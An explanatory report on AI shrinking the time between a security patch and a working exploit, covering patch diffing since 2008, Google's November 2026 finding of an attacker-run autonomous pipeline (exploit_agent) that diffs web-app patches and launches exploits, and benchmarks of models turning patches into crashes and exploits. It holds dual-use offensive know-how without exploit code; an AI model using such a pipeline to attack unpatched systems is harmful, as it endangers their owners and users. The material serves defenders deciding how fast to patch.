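# The shrinking time between a security patch and its exploit after Google's November 2026 findings

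## Why a security patch also helps attackers

A security patch changes software to repair a flaw that attackers could use. Installing patches promptly is old and good advice, but releasing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw. The patch changes the code where the flaw is, so anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them and locate it. Everyone who has not yet installed the patch is still running the version with the flaw.

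Attackers were turning patches into exploits long before language models existed, but it took skilled people. That may be changing. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a September study by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. In November, Google described an attackers' AI system, exploit_agent, that turned patches into exploits without human involvement, as reported in Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). How much that matters depends on how long attackers used to need and how long defenders take to install a patch.

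### The basic terms

Suppose several hundred public libraries run the same reservation program, each on its own server. When a reader logs in and clicks on a reservation, the program shows the book's title and the name and home address of whoever reserved it. But the programmers forgot to make the program check that the reservation belongs to that reader.

That is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is a mistake in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, here perhaps a short script that requests other people's reservations and saves the addresses. When the maker learns of the flaw, it adds the missing check and sends the changed program to the libraries. The change is the *patch*, and installing it is *patching*. Once the flaw is public, it usually has a *CVE number*, an identifier such as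 CVE-2026-19145, so that the maker, the libraries and the security firms know they mean the same flaw.

If someone was already using the vulnerability to collect addresses before the maker had a patch, it was a *zero-day*. Once the patch is out, the vulnerability becomes an *n-day*, a publicly known flaw that remains at every library that has not installed the patch. An attacker who wants a zero-day has to find a flaw that the maker has missed, whereas someone else has already found the n-day. The 2022 *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it.

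### What a patch gives away

A large program can have millions of lines of code, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one flaw. *Patch comparison* (also called patch diffing) means comparing the code before and after a patch to work out which flaw the patch fixes. In the library program, the comparison shows one new line, which checks whether the reservation belongs to this reader. Anyone who sees that line can tell that the old version lacks this check.

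Real patches are often nearly as revealing. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) pointed out that software makers change as little as they can, so the differences are fairly easy to read. Commercial software is somewhat harder to compare because outsiders see only the compiled program, and build tools rearrange its layout from one version to the next. But by 2008, some comparison tools could already ignore layout changes and compare the logic.

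The text published with a patch narrows the search further. Google's release notes from August 2026 list one Chrome flaw with its CVE number, a severity of "High" and the words "Use after free in Translate" (Google, 2026). A use-after-free is a mistake in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, and Translate is the part of the browser that translates pages. An attacker therefore learns the kind of mistake and the component it is in from a single line. An advisory, the maker's public notice about a flaw, may also list the affected versions and what an attacker could gain. Makers have good reason to publish these details, since their customers need them to decide how urgent a patch is.

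Withholding details of a flaw does not help much either. In 2003 the group that discovered the Windows flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to publish any. The Errata Security post gives a first-hand account of what happened at another firm, which could not write a rule to detect attacks without knowing what the flaw was. Its researchers compared the patched and unpatched code, worked out the flaw and built their own exploit to test the rule. Attackers can use the same method. Later that year Microsoft moved to monthly patches, released on what became known as Patch Tuesday, and people soon nicknamed the next day Exploit Wednesday.

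### Fixes that are public before the release

With open-source software, attackers may not have to wait for the patch to be released. Developers add each fix to a public repository, where anyone can read it before users get it in the next release. The Chrome team calls this interval the patch gap. Ressler (2023), in *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, warned Chrome's developers that attackers watch the repository during the gap, and told them not to bother disguising their fixes because attackers would work around the disguise.

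Google has responded by releasing updates more often. According to TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*, this cut the median gap from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78, around the end of 2019. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that a fix taking the ordinary route still typically needs weeks to reach most users, so the team copies fixes straight into the current release depending on their severity. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* explains that new versions have come out every two weeks since Chrome 153, partly to keep the gap small.

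The developers of Linux, the operating system kernel that most servers run, have largely given up on secrecy. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* argues that small closed groups tend to produce worse fixes. It lets developers hold back a finished fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, if the flaw is not yet public. Anyone who finds a flaw with AI help must treat it as public from the start, since other researchers often find the same one on the same day. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) says the developers do keep the reproducer private, meaning the code or steps that trigger the flaw. They also leave any explanation of how to exploit the flaw out of the public note on the fix. Attackers can still read the fix, but they have to work out for themselves how to exploit the flaw.

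Madhavapeddy (2026), a software maintainer, thinks he has seen this happen. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, he describes posting a fix for a web library publicly in August so that colleagues could review it, which normally happens a week or two before a release. About ten minutes later, his own web server was receiving requests that matched the flaw. This is one person's reading of one server's logs, and automated scanners try requests of that general type on web servers all the time. The timing could therefore be a coincidence, though it would be unwise to assume so.

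### An automatic method in 2008

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could sometimes get from patch to exploit by itself. They gave their system the unpatched and patched versions of a program, with no description of the flaw. The system had to find an input that made the unpatched version do something unsafe but that the patched version handled safely. "Unsafe" meant breaking a rule set in advance, for example that data from outside must never overwrite certain parts of memory.

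The method relies on the fact that programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check that rejects bad input. An input that fails the new check in P′ is a good candidate for attacking P, which has no such check. In the library program, the new line rejects requests for other people's reservations, which the old version wrongly answered. The system expressed the conditions for reaching and failing the new check as a mathematical formula, then used a solver to search for a value that satisfied it. The researchers then confirmed the result on the unpatched program.

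The researchers tried this on five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for every one. With the quickest of their three methods for each program, this took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, including the time for the comparison. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws.

Those are striking numbers for 2008, but they come with a good many conditions:

- The system handled only flaws that the maker had repaired by adding an input check. If the maker had enlarged a storage area so that long inputs fitted, the case was out of scope.
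- None of the three methods worked on all five programs. The best managed four.
- Three of the exploits at first only crashed the program. To take control, the researchers had to launch the attack over and over until the program's memory happened to be laid out the right way.
- The times are for the check that turned out to matter, and some of the groundwork was human. For a flaw in Internet Explorer, the researchers started from a web page that already called the faulty routine.

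Brumley and colleagues were nonetheless worried because patches take time to reach every machine. An earlier study of Windows Update had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines it observed to check for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch early and had an exploit within minutes could attack machines whose owners had not yet had a chance to install it. One remedy the researchers discussed was to send patches out encrypted and publish the short key later, so that everybody could open them at once.

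Errata Security called the paper overstated because it automated only one step of several, and the quickest one. The firm said the harder steps were getting an input from the outside world to the faulty code, then turning a crash into control of the machine (which could take several days), then adapting the result to each version of the target. Its complaint that these were not working exploits goes a bit far, since one of the five could read protected files on a web server, which is all an attacker would want from that flaw. But its account of which steps took the most time came from experience, since it built exploits from patches itself a couple of times a month.

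Ollmann (2008), in a blog post that borrows the paper's title, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, argued that criminals had little reason to pay for an automatic tool. Only skilled reverse engineers could build and maintain a reliable one, and they could already write exploits by hand fast enough to satisfy whoever was paying them.

Neither critic thought that defenders had much time. Errata Security reckoned that somebody would probably have a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch. But skilled labour was scarce and presumably went to the most promising flaws, which would have left many lesser ones unexploited. The slow parts of the work were reading unfamiliar code, guessing, trying something and adjusting it. A solver of 2008 could not do that, but language models can at least attempt it. *Patch2Vuln* (2026), which treats the 2008 paper as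 the rigorous starting point of the field, tests AI agents on compiled Linux patches, and Madhavapeddy's own agent wrote an exploit for the flaw in his library in under a minute. If the labour is no longer scarce, Ollmann's argument fails, and attackers could exploit the lesser flaws too.

### Three ways to measure the time

Five events matter for each flaw: a developer writes the fix, the maker releases the patch, somebody produces the first working exploit, somebody carries out the first attack, and the owner of a particular system installs the patch. They often happen in that order, but not always. With a zero-day, the exploit and the first attack come before the fix. In other cases, a careful owner installs the patch before any exploit exists.

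People tend to run together three different measurements on this timeline.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-to-exploit window | The maker releases the patch | The first working exploit exists |
| Time to exploit | The maker releases the patch or the flaw becomes public | The first known attack |
| Exposure time | A working exploit exists | The owner of this system installs the patch |

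The patch-to-exploit window is the interval that AI might shrink to minutes. It is also the hardest to observe, because whoever writes the first exploit rarely announces it. Security firms publish time to exploit, which depends on somebody noticing an attack. Since an attack needs an exploit, time to exploit is normally longer than the window when both are measured from the patch. For a zero-day, time to exploit is negative. With open-source software, the window can also be zero or negative if an attacker reads the fix in the repository and finishes the exploit before the release.

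Unlike the other two, exposure time is specific to each system, so two firms that run the same software can be exposed to the same flaw for very different lengths of time. Exposure ends only when the patch takes effect. Chrome, for instance, downloads updates in the background but applies them at the next restart, and Google says that waiting for users to restart can add significantly to the risk.

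### How installation speed decides exposure

Suppose a software maker releases a patch, and a firm installs it on one machine 14 days later. A second machine running the same software updates itself after 12 hours. The 14-day delay is not necessarily negligent. NIST lists legitimate reasons for delay, including testing, scheduled outages, limited staff and, for some safety-critical equipment, certification required before installation.

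As long as the exploit appears after the patch, the exposure time is the installation time minus the patch-to-exploit window, or zero if the patch goes in first. If the exploit takes 10 days, the firm is exposed for 14 − 10 = 4 days. The other cases work the same way:

| First exploit arrives after | Firm that installs on day 14 | Machine that updates after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4 days | None |
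| 1 day | 13 days | None |
| 15 minutes | 13 days, 23 hours, 45 minutes | 11 hours, 45 minutes |

For the firm, which installs the patch on day 14, most of the added exposure comes from the window between patch and exploit shrinking to one day. Going from 10 days to 1 day adds nine days of exposure, while going from 1 day to 15 minutes adds less than one more. An exploit ready at the moment of release would add only another 15 minutes to nearly two weeks. The firm's exposure now depends almost entirely on how quickly it installs the patch. With a 15-minute window, installing at hour 12 instead of day 14 removes 13 and a half days of exposure, or about 96% of it.

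The self-updating machine is patched before an exploit that takes a day to develop is ready, but an exploit that takes 15 minutes leaves it exposed for nearly half a day. Whether attackers need minutes or a day therefore matters much more to an organisation that patches within hours than to one that patches every two weeks. Exposure does not always lead to a break-in, since an attacker still has to find the machine, reach it and choose to attack it.

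## What Google found in November 2026, and whether it shows exploits within minutes

The most direct evidence that attackers have automated turning patches into exploits comes from the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on attackers' use of AI by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). The edition published on 16 November 2026 is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Most press coverage focused on exploit_agent, the system that turned patches into exploits without human involvement.

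None of the detailed press accounts gives a time from patch to exploit for exploit_agent. Some coverage mentions minutes, but those figures come from a different attack and measure something else.

### How exploit_agent works

GTIG found exploit_agent on a staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data during an operation. The operator had left the server open to the internet. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes exploit_agent as a chain of several *AI agents*, which are language models set up to work towards a goal step by step, using tools. The agents used both frontier models, the most capable available, and models that ran locally.

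The system goes through the same steps for each patch:

1. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after the patch.
2. It infers from the difference which flaw the patch repairs.
3. It drafts an exploit for that flaw.
4. It runs the exploit.

Brumley's 2008 system needed researchers to pick the programs and do the preparatory work, whereas exploit_agent monitors for new patches and then attacks. InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that exploit_agent could also gather information about the systems it had broken into.

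*Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google published an excerpt showing the system at work. In the excerpt, exploit_agent examines the access controls of Spectra, a plugin for the website software WordPress. Access controls are checks on who may see or change what, like the one missing from the library program.

Web applications are probably the easiest place for a system like this to succeed. WordPress plugins, for example, come as readable source code, so the attacker does not have to reverse-engineer a compiled program. If the flaw is a missing check, the exploit may be just a request that the application should have refused. The attacker does not have to turn a crash into control of the machine, which was Errata Security's slowest step in 2008. The vulnerable software also usually runs on public websites, where anyone can reach it.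 The finding is therefore much weaker evidence about patches for browsers or operating systems, where those harder steps remain.

Riley reports that GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to give a language model patched flaws (n-days) than to have it hunt for zero-days, because the material to study for an n-day is finite. The lines changed by the patch give the model a place to start.

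Running several models around the clock costs money, but attackers do not always pay for it themselves. In the same report, Google described criminals who steal access to paid AI services or run models on other companies' cloud accounts. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. None of the reporters connects these thefts with exploit_agent, but the thefts suggest that the price of the models deters attackers less than it seems to.

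### Evidence of real attacks

The server also held stolen data that appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education. GTIG found it alongside scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker return to a web server and give it commands. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers, so the attacker was probably breaking into real sites and wanted sole control of them.

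It is less clear how many of the break-ins exploit_agent carried out. The operator could have got into some of the French sites by guessing passwords, which requires neither a patch nor an exploit. Otto and Riley both mention the stolen data and the tools together, but neither says which tool was used to steal which data.

Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with the system. Some AI-generated exploits failed to work, Matthews adds, but the article does not give the proportion. *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response*, on the compliance blog Application Security Standards, gives no dates, victim counts or CVE numbers either. The press accounts therefore don't establish whether the system gets into half of the sites it tries or one in a thousand.

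Google also has little evidence about who was behind it. Otto reports that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. One comment, in a configuration file, is an instruction to enter the API keys (the codes that give a program access to a paid service such as a language model) "right here, not in the chat". Such comments show what language somebody wrote in, or what language a coding assistant was answering in, but not where the operator lives or who, if anyone, is paying. GTIG named no group or state, and the choice of French targets does not establish who was responsible either.

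GTIG found this system because its operator was careless. More careful operators could be running similar ones undetected, so we can infer very little from one discovery about how common they are. GTIG thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using such frameworks, because they are easy to set up, extend with new exploits and run at scale.

### What Google had seen earlier in 2026

Six months earlier, most of Google's examples were of attackers who used AI but ran the operation themselves. In the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals working together planned to use it on a mass scale against a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password,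 but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google discovered the plan and worked with the tool's maker, and this may have prevented the attack.

GTIG had "high confidence", based on the structure and content of the exploits, that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script contained a lot of tutorial-style explanation, a neat textbook layout and a made-up severity score. These are good evidence that a language model wrote the script, but they seem weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code.

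The flaw was a logic error. The developer had written an exception into the two-factor check, based on an assumption about what could be trusted. GTIG argued that language models are good at finding such errors because they can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the code does. Conventional scanners look for crashes and dangerous data flows, so they don't flag this kind of code. If GTIG is right, that would help explain why exploit_agent's operator chose web applications, where mistakes in permission checks are common.

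In May GTIG also reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws (CVEs) and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. A suspected Chinese group had used two agent-based tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. These tools could find and check weaknesses with little supervision, choosing their own next steps.

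The next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) followed on 8 September. Riley recalls that GTIG said it had not observed any fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets. The closest case was a campaign to steal login details. A financially motivated attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions for agents. According to CyberInsider, the attacker built and launched the campaign in less than six hours.

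Between 8 September and 16 November, GTIG went from having seen no such pipeline to reporting one. The technique may have been invented earlier. GTIG's evidence for the September edition came from break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, from its own tracking of attackers and from activity on Google's platforms. A system like exploit_agent could have been running for months without appearing in any of these sources.

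### CAIRN, PentAGI and similar tools

exploit_agent was not the only agent-based system in the November report. GTIG also saw attackers using open-source frameworks for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses. Such tools have legitimate users, but nothing stops anyone else from downloading them. One attacker used a framework called CAIRN while breaking into a target in the US aerospace sector. Between late August and early October, another ran a customised platform built on PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities.

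Riley says these frameworks automate separate steps of live intrusions, which is a more modest claim than the one about exploit_agent. Someone who scans a thousand organisations with PentAGI has automated the search for weak targets, but a person may still decide what to do with the results.

Google was already treating tools of this type as a practical problem before the November report. On 30 October, Mandiant and GTIG advised defenders on intrusions with ARTEX, another such framework, in Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). InternetUA says the FBI had also warned that several groups had been attacking organisations with ARTEX since August.

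The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed this a month later. ThreatRoundup's *CISA: AI Attack Frameworks Are Hitting Agencies, Same Old Holes* (2026) summarises an alert that CISA wrote with Canada's Cyber Centre and issued on 30 November. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI attack frameworks, including CAIRN and PentAGI, against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. In CISA's view, the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more victims and try more routes, while using the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities. CISA did not publish details of any incident.

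The frameworks are fast, but their agents leave many traces because they try every approach they can find. GTIG said this makes the tools easier to detect for now, but it expects later versions to be harder to spot.

### How much of the attack ran without a human

Reporters interpreted Google's claim of full automation differently. Otto writes that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran without human involvement at any stage. Riley makes the narrower claim that the framework turned patches into exploits without human involvement. Arghire's (2026) *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* is closer to Riley's account, since weaponizing a flaw means making an exploit for it.

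The difference matters because an exploit is usually only the start of an intrusion. Once inside, an attacker typically explores the network, collects passwords, moves on to other machines and copies out data. Reporters mostly quote Google on the steps before that. Otto quotes GTIG as saying that attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), in the newspaper The Hill, quotes a Google press statement that similarly covers scanning updates, working out the flaw and building an attack for it.

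Mancini also reports that GTIG's analysts now put the threat at "Stage 5", where AI models carry out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That is hard to reconcile with an attack in which no human took part.

According to InternetUA, GTIG expects fairly simple attacks with little or no human involvement within the next three months, and more complex ones, in which agents carry out nearly the whole intrusion, within six. This forecast also suggests that GTIG did not think it had already seen one of the simpler attacks from start to finish, since it would be strange to predict one if it had. InternetUA got the forecast from BleepingComputer, so some of the precise wording may have been lost.

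Some evidence also supports Otto's version. The server held scripts for the later stages of an intrusion, and exploit_agent could apparently gather information about systems it had already entered. Perhaps the agents ran those scripts themselves, but none of the reporters says they did, and the operator could just as easily have run them by hand.

Somebody also had to set up the system, supply the API keys and presumably decide which software to watch. The evidence best supports the view that AI did the work between a patch appearing and an exploit running, while one or more people prepared the system and may have done much of what followed. This is already bad news for an organisation deciding how soon to install a patch. The patch protects against the exploit, so the deadline for installing it is the same whether a person or an agent would have copied out the data afterwards.

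### Google as a seller of defences

Google has a commercial interest in how people read these findings. On the day of the report, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents the move to autonomous attacks alongside a product, Google AI Threat Defense. The product combines Google's Gemini models with Mandiant's expertise and tools that find flaws and patch them automatically. In the press statement, Google asks readers to imagine "a hacker that doesn't eat, sleep, or get tired", and John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind.

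This is a reason to put less weight on phrases like "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" than on what GTIG found on the server, but it doesn't make the findings false. Google also published details that a company would be unlikely to stress in a sales pitch, including that AI-written exploits often fail and that the tools leave signs of their use. Hultquist said that attackers mostly still target known, unfixed problems without groundbreaking new methods, but "with much greater speed and scale".

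CISA has no such product to sell, and its alert supports the general claim that attackers are using agent-based frameworks in real intrusions. But exploit_agent is not among the five frameworks the alert names. Everything in the press accounts about exploit_agent, the system most relevant to the question of patches, comes from Google.

### Where "minutes" came from

Several short times appeared in reports about Google's 2026 findings. It is easy to run them together, although they measure quite different things.

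| Time | What happened in that time | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Attackers went from a first foothold in one network to control of the whole network | Riley |
| Under six hours | An attacker built and launched a campaign to steal login details | CyberInsider |
| Within a day | Researchers using language models wrote working exploits for two newly disclosed flaws | Riley |
| About 24 hours | Supposedly Google's estimate of how long defenders have to patch systems that face the internet | Faisal |

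The figure of minutes comes from a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in their print management servers, which run PaperCut software. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, found that in one break-in the attacker became a domain administrator, with control of the computers on the organisation's Windows network, within minutes of getting in. That is alarming for anyone who has to respond to a break-in, but it measures the time after the exploit had worked, not how long the exploit took to write.

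The six-hour campaign aimed to collect login details, and neither ITPro nor CyberInsider says that it began with a patch. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes a description of it as "a mass exploitation campaign in just six hours", which on its own could likewise be misread to mean that the attackers developed exploits in that time.

The one-day figure for PaperCut comes closest to measuring the time from patch to exploit. However, researchers wrote those exploits, and Riley counts from the disclosure of the flaws. Attackers had already been exploiting both flaws as zero-days, so the figure does not show how fast an attacker can develop an exploit from a patch.

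Faisal attributes the 24-hour estimate to Google's researchers, but Otto, Riley and Matthews do not mention anything similar in their accounts of the same report. The estimate may be a misreading of the one-day result for PaperCut, so it is safer not to treat it as Google's figure. InternetUA says that attackers can now prepare their tools "almost immediately" after an update, but gives no measurement.

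For some flaws, exploit_agent could still work within minutes. When people develop exploits, much of the time between patch and exploit can be spent waiting, because somebody has to notice the patch, decide that it is worth the effort and get around to it. A system that compares code continuously removes most of that delay. The remaining time depends on how long each attempt takes and how often attempts fail.

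Suppose that drafting and trying one exploit takes 10 minutes. If each attempt has a one-in-two chance of working, the system needs 20 minutes on average. If the chance is one in 50, it needs 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. Running ten attempts at a time would cut that to about 55 minutes but raise the rate of spending on models roughly tenfold. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which favors the attacker, since a model may well repeat the same mistake. If the model cannot exploit a flaw at all, more attempts will not help.

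These numbers are invented, but they show why the missing success rate matters. The same system could take minutes with an easy flaw and most of a day with a harder one, and "continuous" and "automatic" would describe both cases. To measure the window for exploit_agent, GTIG would need to know when each patch came out and when the system first had a working exploit. Logs on the staging server might contain the time of the first working exploit, if the operator kept any. Without them, the better evidence on speed comes from tests in which researchers give a model a published fix and time its work.

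## How well AI turns published fixes into exploits in tests

Since 2024, researchers have been testing how often AI can write exploits for known flaws, and some have also recorded the time and cost. In a test Anthropic published in June 2026, its best model's fastest results were about 12 minutes to get from a Firefox patch to an input that crashed the unpatched code, and just under an hour to get to an exploit that took control of it. The model took hours on other flaws and failed to exploit more than half of them.

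The tests count different things as success, so their percentages are hard to compare. Some researchers accept a crash, while others require an exploit that runs the attacker's own code.

### Early tests with and without the advisory

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 recent n-days, mostly in web applications. The models saw the text of the CVE entry and had tools such as a web browser and a terminal. The researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries, although only 40% of its runs succeeded. The other nine models exploited none.

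When the researchers removed the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. It still identified the correct flaw in five cases, including the one it exploited. The description evidently helped with writing the exploit as well as finding the flaw, although the result is often read as showing that models could exploit flaws but not find them. The sample was small, though, and the agent could search the web, where it may have found other people's write-ups.

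A year later, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar test on a much larger scale. The paper's system, CVE-Genie, collects the advisory, patch and source code for a CVE, installs the vulnerable version and writes an exploit. A separate program checks the exploit, and another model looks for weaknesses in that check. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 recent CVEs (51%), in up to three runs each, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. In earlier trials, a successful reproduction took about 18 minutes on average, including installation. About half of the advisories already contained a demonstration of the attack, but 231 of the CVEs it reproduced had no demonstration in the advisory.

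The researchers also retested CVE-Genie on 15 flaws it could reproduce reliably, this time withholding some of the information. It reproduced 11 without the advisory, 10 without the patch and 9 with only the short CVE description. Both documents clearly help, though a difference of one flaw means little in a sample of 15. CVE-Genie often used up its budget searching unrelated code when it lacked the patch, and mostly failed at setting up the software or checking the result when it lacked the advisory.

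CVE-Genie produced a working exploit for a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that reads database queries, from just the patch and a one-sentence description. This took nine minutes and cost $0.67. The developer had unintentionally helped by including a regression test in the patch, which checks that the flaw does not come back and contained nearly the same input as the exploit. The exploit only makes the program fail and does not give the attacker control.

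Memory-corruption flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, looked much harder in 2025. For *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 of them from 188 open-source projects. They gave models a description of each flaw and the unpatched code, and asked for an input that crashed the old version but not the patched one. GPT-5 had the best result, succeeding on 22% of a sample of 300 flaws. In a test with GPT-4.1, adding the patch and a crash report raised the success rate considerably.

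Scores on this test then rose quickly. Tech Jack Solutions, which collects published CyberGym scores, lists 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, a figure from Anthropic's April 2026 system card. The model was tested on the full set, with one attempt per flaw. Anthropic had not released it to the public at the time.

### From a crash to control

A crash shows that an attacker has found the flaw and can trigger it. To take control, the attacker usually has to use the flaw to read and write chosen parts of memory, then get past defences meant to prevent this. Three tests from the first half of 2026 show how much harder it is to take control than to cause a crash.

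In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max only to trigger crashes. They gave it the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, but no advisory or internet access. Security researchers had already exploited all 100 flaws for a Google reward programme. The agent crashed the kernel in 56 cases, after 12 minutes on average and always within 34 minutes. An attempt cost $4.02 on average, including the failures.

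Each Linux patch comes with a note from the developer. The agent succeeded with six of the eight flaws whose notes included steps to trigger the problem, and with six of the 13 whose notes did not mention a problem. These numbers are small, but they suggest that leaving out such details, as the Linux developers try to do, slows attackers somewhat but does not stop them.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far models get after the crash. They used 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, with all its normal defences on. For each flaw, the models were given a short description and the patch, and had three runs. The researchers divided the route from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code into 16 steps, each of which a program could check.

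GPT-5.5, one of the strongest public models at the time, triggered 27 of the 41 flaws but did not get full control through any of them in the main test. It got full control through one when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. The other seven public models did not get full control through any. Mythos Preview got full control through 18, at about $204 per run.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The models received a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. To succeed, a model had to run unauthorised code and use it to fetch a secret value. AI judges then checked that it had used the intended flaw. With a two-hour limit and the main defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Their successful attempts took an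 average of about 55 and 50 minutes, respectively.

The researchers then switched on the standard defences, which have been around for years, and repeated the successful cases. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but Mythos Preview still succeeded with 45 of the 157 flaws it had exploited before, and GPT-5.5 with 21 of its 120.

The 17% could understate the danger. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, in which case no model could score 100%. GPT-5.5 took control 90 more times by using a different flaw from the one it was assigned. The researchers had good reason not to count these exploits, but they would work just as well for an attacker.

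### How many minutes from the patch

Of the tests, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the time between a patch and its exploit. The researchers measured time from when the model received the patch. They used 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, where the source code is public, and 21 in the Windows kernel, where it isn't. The table gives the results for Mythos Preview. The time for the slowest Windows exploit comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

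| | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | The code changes, the component and the severity | The compiled old and new versions, a comparison of them, and the advisory |
| Flaws that it used to cause a crash | 14 of 18 | 18 of 21 |
| First crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws that it fully exploited | 8 of 18 | 8 of 21 |
| Last exploit | Roughly 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |

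For Firefox, a full exploit had to read a secret file that the engine cannot normally reach, and had to fail on the patched version. The first full exploit took just under an hour. For Windows, the exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The 31-minute result, which Axios calls a "proof-of-concept exploit", was a crash rather than a working attack.

These times need a few qualifications:

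- They are the best of three attempts. For Firefox, the researchers added the fastest time to a crash and the fastest time from there to an exploit.
- The Windows times leave out about two hours of automatic preparation, in which other software translated the compiled files into something more readable and compared them.
- The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine by itself. To take over a computer through the full browser, an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get out of the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the machine.
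- The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

Mozilla puts its fixes in a public repository before it releases them. For the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited first, the release came 18 days after the fix. An attacker with this model could have had the exploit more than two weeks before anyone could install the patch, so the patch-to-exploit window would have been negative.

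In the Substack post *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, valmarelox claims even shorter times, describing a system that reads the advisory and the patch and produces a working exploit in 10 to 15 minutes for about $1. However, the system also writes the vulnerable application on which it tests the exploit. A successful test can show that the model understood the flaw, but a real product may use the faulty code differently or not let outsiders reach it. The times are plausible for simple flaws, since they are close to the nine minutes CVE-Genie needed for sqlparse, but they are weak evidence of how quickly AI could exploit flaws in browsers or operating systems.

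### Newer models

The results from May and June 2026 are already out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 had struggled to take control through a single flaw four months earlier. Because Astra's training data might have included material about those flaws, OpenAI put together a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. On this set too, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

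According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. That is more than twice the 17% that Mythos Preview scored in May, though the time limits and other settings may have differed.

Tests have underestimated new models before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some early doubts about Mythos Preview came from people who had tried an earlier version. Assessments changed after testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the April version. Many of the older tests were also so easy for the best models that large differences in ability barely affected the scores.

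### What a working exploit costs when most attempts fail

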